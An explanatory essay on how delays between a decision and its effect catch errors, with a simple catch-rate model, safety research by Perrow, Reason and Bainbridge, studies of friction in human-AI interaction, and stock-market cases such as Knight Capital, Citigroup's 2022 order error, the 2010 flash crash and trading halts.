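# Delays between decision and physical effect as an uncounted safety margin

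## How a delay between deciding and doing catches errors

Most actions take effect some time after someone chooses them. A shop orders stock, and a lorry delivers it on Thursday. A doctor writes a prescription, and a nurse gives the drug some hours later. The *gap between decision and effect* is the time between a person or program choosing an action and that action changing something in the world. People use this time to notice mistakes and reverse them, often without thinking of it as a safety measure. Automation tends to shorten the gap, sometimes from days to fractions of a second, and the people who shorten it usually want speed and have no particular reason to ask what purpose the delay served.

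In June 2020 a man in Germany tried to buy a Tesla Model 3 on the company's website, but the order would not go through, so he kept trying for two hours. When the site finally accepted the order, it also accepted his 27 other attempts, and he had bought 28 cars for about 1.4 million euros. *Man mistakenly buys 28 Tesla cars online* (Inquirer Technology, 2020) takes the story from a Reddit post by the man's son, so the details rest on the family's account. Customer support cancelled all 28 orders after a phone call. Cars take days or weeks to reach a buyer, which left time for the call, though nothing in the story suggests that Tesla had designed the delay to catch mistakes. If he had been buying shares, he would probably have owned them before he could call to cancel.

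### Delays that nobody designed

The wait for a car is an *incidental delay*, which exists for practical reasons, such as shipping or retyping, and which nobody meant as a safeguard. Organisations also build delays on purpose. A *checkpoint* stops an action until a person or program approves it, and a *hold* is a fixed waiting time during which someone can still cancel a chosen action. Unlike an incidental delay, a checkpoint or hold has an owner who proposed it and wrote down its purpose, and anyone who wants to remove it has to argue with that owner.

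*Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects examples of deliberate delays in computing. The iPhone locks its user out for a while after a mistyped passcode, and for longer after each further mistake. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Neither delay gives anyone time to reconsider a bad decision. The lockout slows down a person guessing passcodes, and IEX installed the coil for fairness between fast and slow traders. A deliberate delay therefore doesn't necessarily catch errors, and an incidental one may still be useful.

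Research on privacy helps show why the protection from an incidental delay is "hidden". Harry Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argued that law is only part of what protects privacy. Much of the protection came from the difficulty of finding and combining large amounts of information about a person. Surden called such barriers latent structural constraints, and contrasted them with explicit ones such as a fence. Society relied on them much as it relies on law, but policymakers didn't see them, and new technology could remove them suddenly without anyone voting to do so. The protection from incidental delays goes uncounted in the same way. The analogy is imperfect, since Surden's constraints hold back people who want to do something unwelcome, while an incidental delay mostly helps people who would be glad to have their mistake pointed out.

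A firm might replace a two-day paper process with an instant one. Its business case would count the days saved on each order and the clerks' hours. Its risk assessment would cover the effect on existing safeguards but omit the two-day delay, because nobody had recorded it as a safeguard. The firm would therefore treat removing the delay as pure gain. If more bad orders got through afterwards, people would most likely blame staff for becoming careless.

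In *Removing Waste While Preserving Slack*, Tarcisio Saurin (2017) described a version of this in construction. "Lean" management, a set of methods for cutting waste from production, can remove the slack a project needs to handle the unexpected. Saurin thought the danger was greater because lean has no solid theory of slack, and so no good way to tell useful slack from the rest.

### What a delay needs in order to catch anything

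Plenty of incidental delays catch no errors, and a firm is right to count removing one of those as a gain. Sinclair General Stores, on the Orkney island of Sanday, wanted 80 Easter eggs but ordered 80 cases. The gap between order and delivery didn't catch the mistake. "Having put the order through I thought nothing more of it," the owner, Dan Dafydd, told the radio, according to the BBC's *Orkney shop orders more Easter eggs than population*. The shop received 720 eggs for an island of about 500 people.

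A delay catches an error only if someone is checking, the information that would reveal the error reaches them in time, they have the authority to stop the action, and the action can still be stopped.

For a delay to catch an error, someone has to look at the order again, and nothing prompted Dafydd to do so. Some incidental delays, such as a parcel's time in a lorry, involve no reading. A clerk who retypes a paper order into a computer has to read it, so the retyping provides both time and attention, though the attention may be slight. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on the people who monitor automated factories, Lisanne Bainbridge mentioned the old trick of making operators write a log to keep them alert, and observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

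New evidence can prevent a mistake only if it arrives before the decision takes effect. On Sanday, the telling evidence seems to have been the pile of boxes. Evidence can lag behind events in any system, and the lag shortens the time left to correct an error. *Towards Responsible AI* (Filip Cano Córdoba, 2025) deals with this problem in "shields", programs that check an autonomous system's actions and correct unsafe ones. It extends the classical shielding methods to handle observations that arrive late, as they do in real conditions. People face the same limit. If the gap between decision and effect is five days and the evidence takes four to arrive, they have one day left to act on it.

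A delay is more useful when the person who notices an error has the authority to stop the action, as Tesla's support staff did when they could cancel orders. In many organisations that person has to find someone senior first, which uses up the delay. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, thought this problem had no clean solution in fast and complicated systems. Only the top of the organisation has a complete view, which is a reason to centralise decisions, but only the operators on the spot can make sense of small failures that combine in unexpected ways.

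A delay can catch an error only if someone cancels before the *point of no return*, the moment after which cancelling no longer prevents the effect. One action can have several such points. Tesla took a non-refundable deposit of 100 euros per car, so on the published terms the 2,700 euros for the surplus cars was lost as soon as the order was placed, however quickly the family rang. The other 1.4 million euros or so was still recoverable.

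### A simple model of the catch rate

It helps to put rough numbers on this. Suppose that people can notice a share *f* of wrong actions before they take effect, while the rest look perfectly normal until it's too late. The *time to notice* is how long it takes someone to see that a particular action is wrong; call its average τ, counting only the noticeable errors. Suppose also that an error nobody has spotted yet is as likely to come to light in the next hour as in any other. Then the chance that a noticeable error is still unseen after a delay *D* is e^(−D/τ). The *catch rate*, meaning the share of wrong actions stopped before they take effect, comes out as

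catch rate = f × (1 − e^(−D/τ))

This illustration uses invented values of *f* = 0.6 and τ = 2 days.

| Delay | Share of errors caught | Errors that escape, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 9.9 |
| 1 day | 24% | 7.6 |
| 2 days | 38% | 6.2 |
| 5 days | 55% | 4.5 |
| 10 days | 60% | 4.0 |

Suppose a firm handles 1,000 actions a month, 10 of which are errors. When orders take five days to go out, about 4.5 of those errors go out uncaught. If the firm automates the paperwork and cuts the delay to an hour, about 9.9 do. Cheaper processing usually increases volume, and if volume also grows tenfold, about 99 of 100 errors go out uncaught each month, some 22 times the original number. Most of that increase comes from volume, while the lost delay accounts for a factor of about 2.2. The staff choose as carefully as before, so an auditor who checks how often they choose wrongly will still find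 an error rate of 1%.

The table also shows that lengthening the delay soon adds little. Going from five days to ten catches fewer than five more errors in every hundred, and no delay catches the 40% that nobody can notice. The formula depends on the ratio of *D* to τ, so the firm could still catch 55% of errors with a gap of only an hour if it cut the average time to notice to 24 minutes. A good checkpoint does something similar by putting the right person and the right information in front of the action at once. The section on checkpoints for closed-loop pipelines discusses how long a hold should be.

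The formula is crude, and it fails in ways that matter.

The formula's least realistic assumption is that the chance of noticing an error stays constant. People find many errors at scheduled checks. If the accounts department reviews open orders every Friday, a three-day delay on a Monday order catches nothing, while a five-day delay catches nearly every error the review could find. When people are supposed to watch continuously, their chance of noticing an error starts low, rises, and later falls. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift because they needed that long to get a feel for what the process was doing. She also cited psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, which found that even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing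 happens. The formula therefore overestimates the chance that someone will notice an error in their first ten minutes of watching or in their fourth hour.

Errors also come in batches. The 28 Teslas resulted from one website fault, and one phone call dealt with all of them. When a program makes the choices, a single bad rule can produce hundreds of identical wrong actions, and people then catch nearly all of them or nearly none. The average number of uncaught errors may be the same, but the firm goes for long periods with few and then has many at once.

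Shortening *D* also changes *f* and τ. If a firm eliminates retyping, it also loses the clerk who read the text, and nobody can see some of the errors that the clerk would have seen. Automatic control can make things worse by hiding a fault. Bainbridge explained that the controller keeps correcting against a drift, so the trend doesn't show until it is beyond control. Higher volume can also let more errors through, even if the delay stays the same. Suppose the firm keeps its full five days but puts ten times as many orders past the same staff, and the average time to notice, τ, rises from 2 days to 20. The catch rate drops to about 13%, and 87 of the 100 errors escape.

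Finally, the formula leaves out the time it takes to stop an action. If cancelling takes a time *s*, the useful delay is *D* − *s*, which may be zero. The formula also leaves out the good actions that people cancel by mistake and the harm that waiting can do, for instance to a patient who needs the drug now.

### Actions that keep going

Some wrong actions don't happen once. A mispriced product goes on selling and an open valve goes on leaking. For these the question is how long the harm runs:

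harm = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to stop)

Suppose a web shop lists an item at 20 euros below cost and sells three an hour. Staff notice the error after eight hours and take another hour to correct the page, so the shop loses 60 euros an hour for nine hours, or 540 euros. If automated buyers find the page and buy 3,000 an hour, the same response time leads to a loss of 540,000 euros. To keep the loss to 540 euros, the shop would have to notice and fix the error within about 32 seconds. When the action is a thousand times faster, people have a thousandth of the time to stop it before it does the same damage. The trading firm Knight Capital had this problem with its own order software in 2012.

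People in the room may still take a long time to notice a problem. Perrow's central case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four failures combined, each of which the operators could have handled on its own. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. About two hours passed before someone who had just arrived saw what was happening, and over half the core melted. Perrow wrote that the whole core could have melted without that person.

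The formula suggests two kinds of remedy. A *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a limit, shortens the time to notice and the time to stop. A *staged release* reduces the rate at which an unnoticed error does harm, because the operator applies a change to a small part of the system first and widens it only if nothing goes wrong. Both depend on the rate being roughly steady, or at least predictable. Where one failure sets off others, the rate climbs, and the last hour before anyone notices can do more harm than all the earlier hours combined.

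### Coupling, layers and ironies

The closest precedent for this idea is Perrow's distinction between tight and loose coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow a fixed order and nobody can delay them. According to *Normal Accidents*, from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain period once it has begun. Loosely coupled systems have slack. Perrow's example is a university, where a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher and can retract or delay a mistaken decision.

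Perrow's comparison of loosely and tightly coupled systems distinguishes incidental safeguards from designed ones. Buffers in loosely coupled systems are "fortuitously available", while those in tightly coupled systems are "designed-in, deliberate". Perrow doesn't put it in these terms, but the distinction suggests a risk in automating a loosely coupled process. If automation makes the process tightly coupled, the fortuitous buffers disappear and only designed ones remain, and there may be none of those when the change is made.

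Perrow was mostly interested in whether complex, tightly coupled systems must eventually have an accident that no one could have foreseen. He thought so, and thought society should abandon or drastically redesign the most dangerous ones. The systems-safety paper *Beyond Normal Accidents* calls the theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about coping with complexity. Perrow himself softened his view somewhat after the year 2000, when many computers failed over the date change but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. The argument about lost delay doesn't depend on who is right, because simple systems lose their buffers too, and an order for 80 cases of eggs is a plain mistake in a simple system. Perrow doesn't offer any way to tell how much slack is enough.

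In *Human error*, written for doctors, the psychologist James Reason (2000) described safety as a stack of defences. Engineers build some, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on people or procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, but these holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through only when holes in many layers line up.

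This picture explains why an organisation can lose a delay without noticing. On most days the other layers hold, so the months after automation look like evidence that the waiting was never needed. Reason called this sort of weakness a latent condition, meaning a decision by designers or managers, perhaps a sensible one, that lies dormant until it combines with someone's slip. He was fairly hopeful about latent conditions, because an organisation can find and fix them before anybody gets hurt. But it has to know where to look, and the defences Reason lists are ones a person can point to, with no mention of incidental delays.

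A delay between deciding and doing gives people time to catch errors. It isn't quite a slice in Reason's Swiss cheese model, because it catches nothing by itself, but removing it can open holes in several human layers at once. A second clerk and a supervisor, for example, can both lose their chance to notice a mistake. Reason comes close to this point when he borrows the phrase "a dynamic non-event" to describe reliability. On this view, safety depends on timely human adjustments, which hardly anyone notices because nothing goes wrong. Reason doesn't ask where the time for those adjustments comes from.

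Bainbridge asked what happens to operators when this delay disappears. Her best-known irony is that designers automate a task because the computer does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the computer's work. If the computer decides faster than a person can and uses more variables, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results look generally acceptable. The operator also loses skill through lack of practice, so the person who has to take over in an emergency is worse at the job than the one the computer replaced.

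Her remedies depend heavily on speed. In 1983 she proposed a designed delay. If people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, she wrote, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that people can follow, even where that is technically inefficient. Manual shutdown is usable where the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes and work out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. Where nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

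Bainbridge was writing about operators in control rooms (with examples from the flight deck), so the delays she discusses are short, and the physics of the plant sets most of them. She wasn't writing about delays that management can remove, such as orders sitting in a tray for three days. But her observation that people solve problems impressively well without time pressure, and less well under it, still applies to them.

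### Positive friction

Research on deliberate delay has revived with AI assistants, under the name "positive friction", meaning small obstacles that designers add to make people think. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, sort these obstacles by purpose. Some help people control an impulse, some interrupt automatic behaviour, some prompt people to act, and some make room for exploring at the expense of efficiency. They argue that Amazon's One-Click button removed useful pauses from online shopping and made impulsive purchases easier. Those pauses had come from filling in forms, so this is one of the few places where research on friction touches on incidental delay.

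Experiments give some support to designed friction. Buçinca and colleagues made people wait before an AI assistant's suggestion appeared. According to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), this led to more analytical thinking and less over-reliance on the AI. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) reviews methods that require people to reason before they see the AI's advice, and notes that these often make a system less pleasant to use and can add delay without any benefit. Renée Richardson Gosline worked with a team at the consultancy Accenture on a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. According to MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?*, a medium amount of friction made employees scrutinise the text more without slowing them much.

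Another proposal is to interrupt people only when there is a reason to. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes "selective friction", in which a yellow flag appears if the model's prediction is uncertain. The person still sees the prediction and can *override* the flag, meaning proceed despite the warning. The flag's usefulness depends on how accurate the uncertainty estimate is and how seriously the user takes the warning.

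A delay alone does much less. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with an AI assistant, and held back the start of each answer for 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People behaved much the same at every speed, though they rated the slower answers as more thoughtful, at about 6.1 on a seven-point scale against 5.8 for the two-second answers. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, only five described using it productively, for instance to plan the next question or reread the instructions.

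Delay may still help in some cases despite this result. The participants had nothing to check because they couldn't yet see the answer they were waiting for, and Tan and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone caught an error. The design left out two of the four conditions, someone looking and information in time. The ratings are still troubling, because a pause in the wrong place can make an answer look more considered when nobody has considered it.

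Most of these studies concern delays of seconds or minutes, and *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) notes that existing interventions are often tied to one task or behaviour, so their results may not generalise. The studies are also of limited use for full automation, because the friction acts on a person who is about to read, write or decide something. In a *closed loop*, a system plans an action, carries it out, measures the result and chooses the next action without waiting for a person, so there is nobody to slow down. A designer can still add a twenty-hour hold to such a loop, but unless someone is assigned to read the plan during the hold, or a program checks it, the same action goes ahead later.

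## Automated orders and trading halts in stock markets

Buying shares used to take several people. A customer telephoned a broker, the broker wrote a ticket and sent it to the exchange, and a clerk handed it to a floor broker, who looked for someone willing to trade. The brokers and the clerk each had to read the order, and any of them could ring back and ask whether the customer really meant ten thousand shares. It is hard to say how many mistakes they caught, because a mistake corrected before the trade left no trace in the trading record.

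Computers now carry an order from a trader's screen to an exchange in a fraction of a second. Once the exchange has matched a buyer with a seller, neither can cancel the trade alone, so traders have almost no time to withdraw many orders after sending them.

The gap between a trade and its settlement, when the shares and money change hands, has shrunk too. In the United States it used to be five business days and is now one. The change has a limited effect on catching bad decisions, since a buyer who regretted a purchase the next morning couldn't simply cancel it under the old timetable either. The longer gap mainly gave clerks time to discover that two firms had recorded the same trade differently, and gave exchanges time to annul absurd trades before anybody had delivered anything. Shortening it made markets safer in one respect, because a firm now has less time to go bankrupt while it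 owes money on its trades.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of software that nobody had meant to run. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the fault to Knight's order router in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The router took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill it. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was full, and didn't retest the function. From then on, Power Peg, if called, would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was full.

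In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code would replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the code on the router's eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one server and no second technician checked the work. The flag would therefore still activate Power Peg on that server, instead of the new code. Installing the code in stages had little chance of revealing the fault because the exchange's programme hadn't started.

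The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, after some customers had sent orders for pre-market trading. An internal system began emailing a group of staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error, and it sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read such messages, and nobody acted on them.

In the 45 minutes after the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold by mistake. Its loss on these positions averaged roughly $10 million for each minute the program ran.

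Knight took forty-five minutes to stop the orders, although its senior staff saw at the open that something was wrong. Large positions were building up in an account that the firm used for trades its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account collected trades from several sources, so the staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show position limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when volume was high, so its figures were wrong that morning. Staff had also received emails that named Power Peg, but nobody used them to diagnose the fault.

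Staff could have disconnected the router without understanding what was wrong with it. But Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect, and disconnecting on a hunch would have been expensive for a firm with so many customers. The technology team therefore looked for the cause while the router kept trading, which lengthened the time to stop in the earlier formula for continuing harm.

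The team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made matters worse. Reverting a recent change is a standard remedy, but the previous version contained Power Peg. Orders carrying the flag kept arriving, and the seven servers began to mishandle them as the eighth had.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were accumulating, but had not connected it to any automatic control. At the morning's average rate, these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second. The stop might have been a nuisance on ordinary days because the account also held other trades, but Knight already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

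Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011 one of its desks kept using test data from a weekend exercise after trading began on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Limits that act before a trade

When Knight failed, the SEC already had a rule to prevent such failures, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) of November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders above set limits on price, size, credit or capital, and orders that look like duplicates. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

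Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Several of those controls checked orders before they reached the router. They could check 212 reasonable orders, but Knight had no adequate check on the millions of orders the router then sent out. To catch such a malfunction, a pre-trade limit has to come after the last program that can multiply an order. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule.

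On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) to the firm, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value in dollars. A unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the total value. An outside data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

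A pop-up window then showed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override, and the rest were soft. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once. A final window showed the total value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

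| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard limits on individual stocks stopped | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused (missing data, closed markets) | $7 billion |
| Later controls suspended, partway through selling | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade | $24.6 billion |
| The market bought before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

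The hard limits blocked more than half of the order outright. The selling algorithm also gave some protection, because it splits an order into small pieces and trades them over the day to get close to the average market price. As a result, most of the $24.6 billion of orders that no control had stopped was still unsold when the trader cancelled, 14 minutes after selling began. The algorithm was designed to get a better price, so the protection from this delay was incidental. A firm that switched to a faster algorithm would lose that protection, probably without recording the change.

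The trader found the mistake at 09:07 on a separate risk screen, which showed a growing short position of $800 million instead of the expected long position of about $1 billion. Cancelling the order took several attempts and about three more minutes. Because of staff leave, the usual monitoring desk had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That second desk failed to escalate 284 alerts about the order while it telephoned colleagues and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team emailed about the problem at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

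Citigroup lost $48 million, and a leading index of European shares dropped just over 4% within five minutes of the order starting to trade. The firm's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup introduced a $4 billion limit in London eleven days after the accident. That is about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so an order ten times too large would still pass. A tighter limit would catch more mistakes but also block more genuine large trades. Hard limits are good at stopping absurdly large orders, but firms still depend on warnings and attentive people to catch mistaken orders of a plausible size.

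Limits also become outdated. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. The firm raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the accident two years later.

### Five seconds in May 2010

A broker's limits do little when each order is intentional and the danger comes from how the orders affect one another. The standard example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by the staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index that trade only electronically. The fund's program aimed to sell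 at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

That program ran in a closed loop, selling, measuring the volume and selling again. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and resold them, which could raise the volume and make the fund's program sell faster. The price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

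At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes the contract rose by 6.4%. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange before the US Senate, said it rose more than 40 points in the first three minutes, from 1,056.75 to 1,097.

Five seconds is too short to ring a client, and hardly anyone could reconsider an investment in that time. If the pause helped, it did so by breaking the chain in which each program reacted to the last trade, and by giving buyers a moment to put in orders. Unlike the check that floor brokers provided, a pause can work even if nobody notices that anything is wrong. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend using short pauses more for this reason, followed by a coordinated auction to restart trading. They also found that high-frequency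 traders, firms whose programs trade in tiny fractions of a second, didn't cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants.

It is uncertain how much the pause helped, because it happened once and prices that have just dropped 5% for no good reason may attract buyers anyway. Many individual shares kept falling without a pause, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. This rough comparison suggests that the pause helped, although a single company's shares rarely have as many waiting buyers as the E-mini. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, and the settlement gap made that easier because nobody had yet delivered the shares.

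A joint advisory committee to the two regulators liked the pause but, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, thought five seconds might be too short if major news set off the fall. People need more time to absorb news than it takes to interrupt a feedback loop between programs.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Regulators next introduced trading pauses for individual stocks. Under rules the SEC approved in June 2010, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), all US exchanges had to stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. A scheme called limit up-limit down later replaced this rule with price bands. Exchanges refuse to trade a stock outside a moving band around its recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five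 minutes. The bands have the advantage of preventing absurd trades, whereas the earlier rule took effect only after a large price move.

These rules respond to prices, so they can miss an error that doesn't move prices much. Of Knight's 154 stocks, the SEC counted 75 in which the firm made up more than a fifth of the trading and the price moved by more than 5%. A price band would have had less to react to in the other 79, but Knight's position limit would have covered all 154 if it had worked.

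A third kind of stop, a circuit breaker tied to the S&P 500, covers the whole market. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends the trading day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day and don't apply from 3:25 pm.

US exchanges introduced the first version of these halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index had dropped 22.6% in a day the previous October. *Critical Market Crashes* gives the argument for them: brokers needed time to contact their clients and get new instructions or more money, so the halts lasted one or two hours. In 1996 the exchanges halved them, citing technological progress in handling large imbalances between buyers and sellers. Even this deliberate delay shrank as trading systems got faster, although clients need about as long as before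 to decide what to do.

The early halts also had a design fault, because their triggers were set in Dow points instead of percentages. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. According to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the lower trigger, 250 points, was a 12% fall when the exchanges introduced it. They raised it to 350 points in 1997, but by 27 October that year, when the rule stopped trading for the first time, 350 points was only a 4.54% fall. The market reopened after half an hour, fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit the next trigger, which closed it for the day. SEC staff thought the halts had come far too early.

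At the time of the flash crash, the exchanges set the triggers at falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, which were too loose to halt trading when the Dow fell about 9% that afternoon. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading, because the lowest trigger didn't apply after 2:30 pm and the crash began two minutes later. The present levels date from 2012.

The market-wide halt was next triggered in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. It stopped trading four times in eight trading days, always at the 7% level.

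| Date | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu. They were judging rules that their own organisations had written or traded under. Their conclusion may still be right, and they had data and operational experience that few outsiders have, but they had little incentive to look for reasons to scrap the halts.

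The evidence is strongest on how the halts were carried out. They promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. At the Chicago futures exchange, people still stopped trading by hand after hearing of the halt on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

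The working group used price swings from one second to the next to judge whether the halts calmed the market. These swings subsided soon after trading resumed, to about the level of other days that spring. But three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, when trading is often volatile anyway, so the swings would probably have subsided somewhat without them. On 16 March the halt began one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 stocks had traded on their main exchange. Investors had already had the weekend to think about the news, and it is unclear what another 15 minutes added.

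The academic study *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tried to separate the effect of the halts from everything else that happened on those days. It used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in something a policy affected with the change in something it didn't. Right after trading reopened, volatility was higher and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, but trading volume also rose and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall. This is better evidence than the working group's before-and-after comparison, but a clean control is still hard to find because a halt that covers every US share leaves no unhalted US shares to compare with.

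### When traders see the halt coming

A program like Power Peg doesn't take trading halts into account, but investors do. If they fear that a halt is coming, they have a reason to sell while they can, and their selling brings the halt nearer. Economists call this the "magnet effect".

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without trading halts. Investors can't change their holdings during a halt when news arrives, so holding shares through one is risky. As prices approach the level that triggers a halt, fewer investors want to hold shares, and prices have to drop further to attract buyers. That drop makes a halt more likely, which gives the remaining holders a stronger reason to sell. In the model, the halt lowers prices in general and makes them more volatile in the conditions it is meant for.

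To test this, the researchers used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased, and large moves were more likely to be downward. These results fit the model, but fast-falling markets tend to be volatile and busy whether or not a halt is near, so it is difficult to say how much the halt contributed.

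The MWCB Working Group looked for a magnet effect in March 2020 and concluded that the 7% and 13% triggers had none. It pointed out that the index kept falling after each 7% halt and settled at levels unrelated to any trigger. This is weak evidence, because the 7% halt can happen only once a day, so any pull it has is gone by then. The near misses on 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%, and on 16 March, when it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%, are stronger evidence. But in Chen's model a halt becomes more likely as prices approach the trigger, not certain, so two near misses are too few to show whether the effect exists.

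Hui Chen also questioned whether the 2020 halts served any purpose. Chen told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the trigger, and that the market would probably have been fine without a halt. On this view, prices were falling because the news was terrible. Chen would rather have regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading than rely on the size of a fall.

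China had the least success with trading halts. In January 2016 it began halting the whole market when prices fell 5% and closing it for the rest of the day when they fell 7%. The 5% halt took effect on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise prices and delayed the market's adjustment to news, with signs of a magnet effect near the triggers. Individual investors dominate the Chinese market, and its prices normally swing more than American ones, so a 5% fall was less unusual there.

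Like the American triggers of 1997, China's two triggers were close together, and the further one closed the market for the day. After one halt, investors could see the next one coming and expect to be stuck with unwanted shares until the following morning. The MWCB Working Group accepted that this may have added to the selling in 1997, and it declined to rule out a magnet effect at today's 20% trigger, which also ends the day. The evidence best fits a magnet effect that depends on how long the halt will trap investors, since being unable to sell for fifteen minutes is a small risk to most of them and being unable to sell overnight is a larger one.

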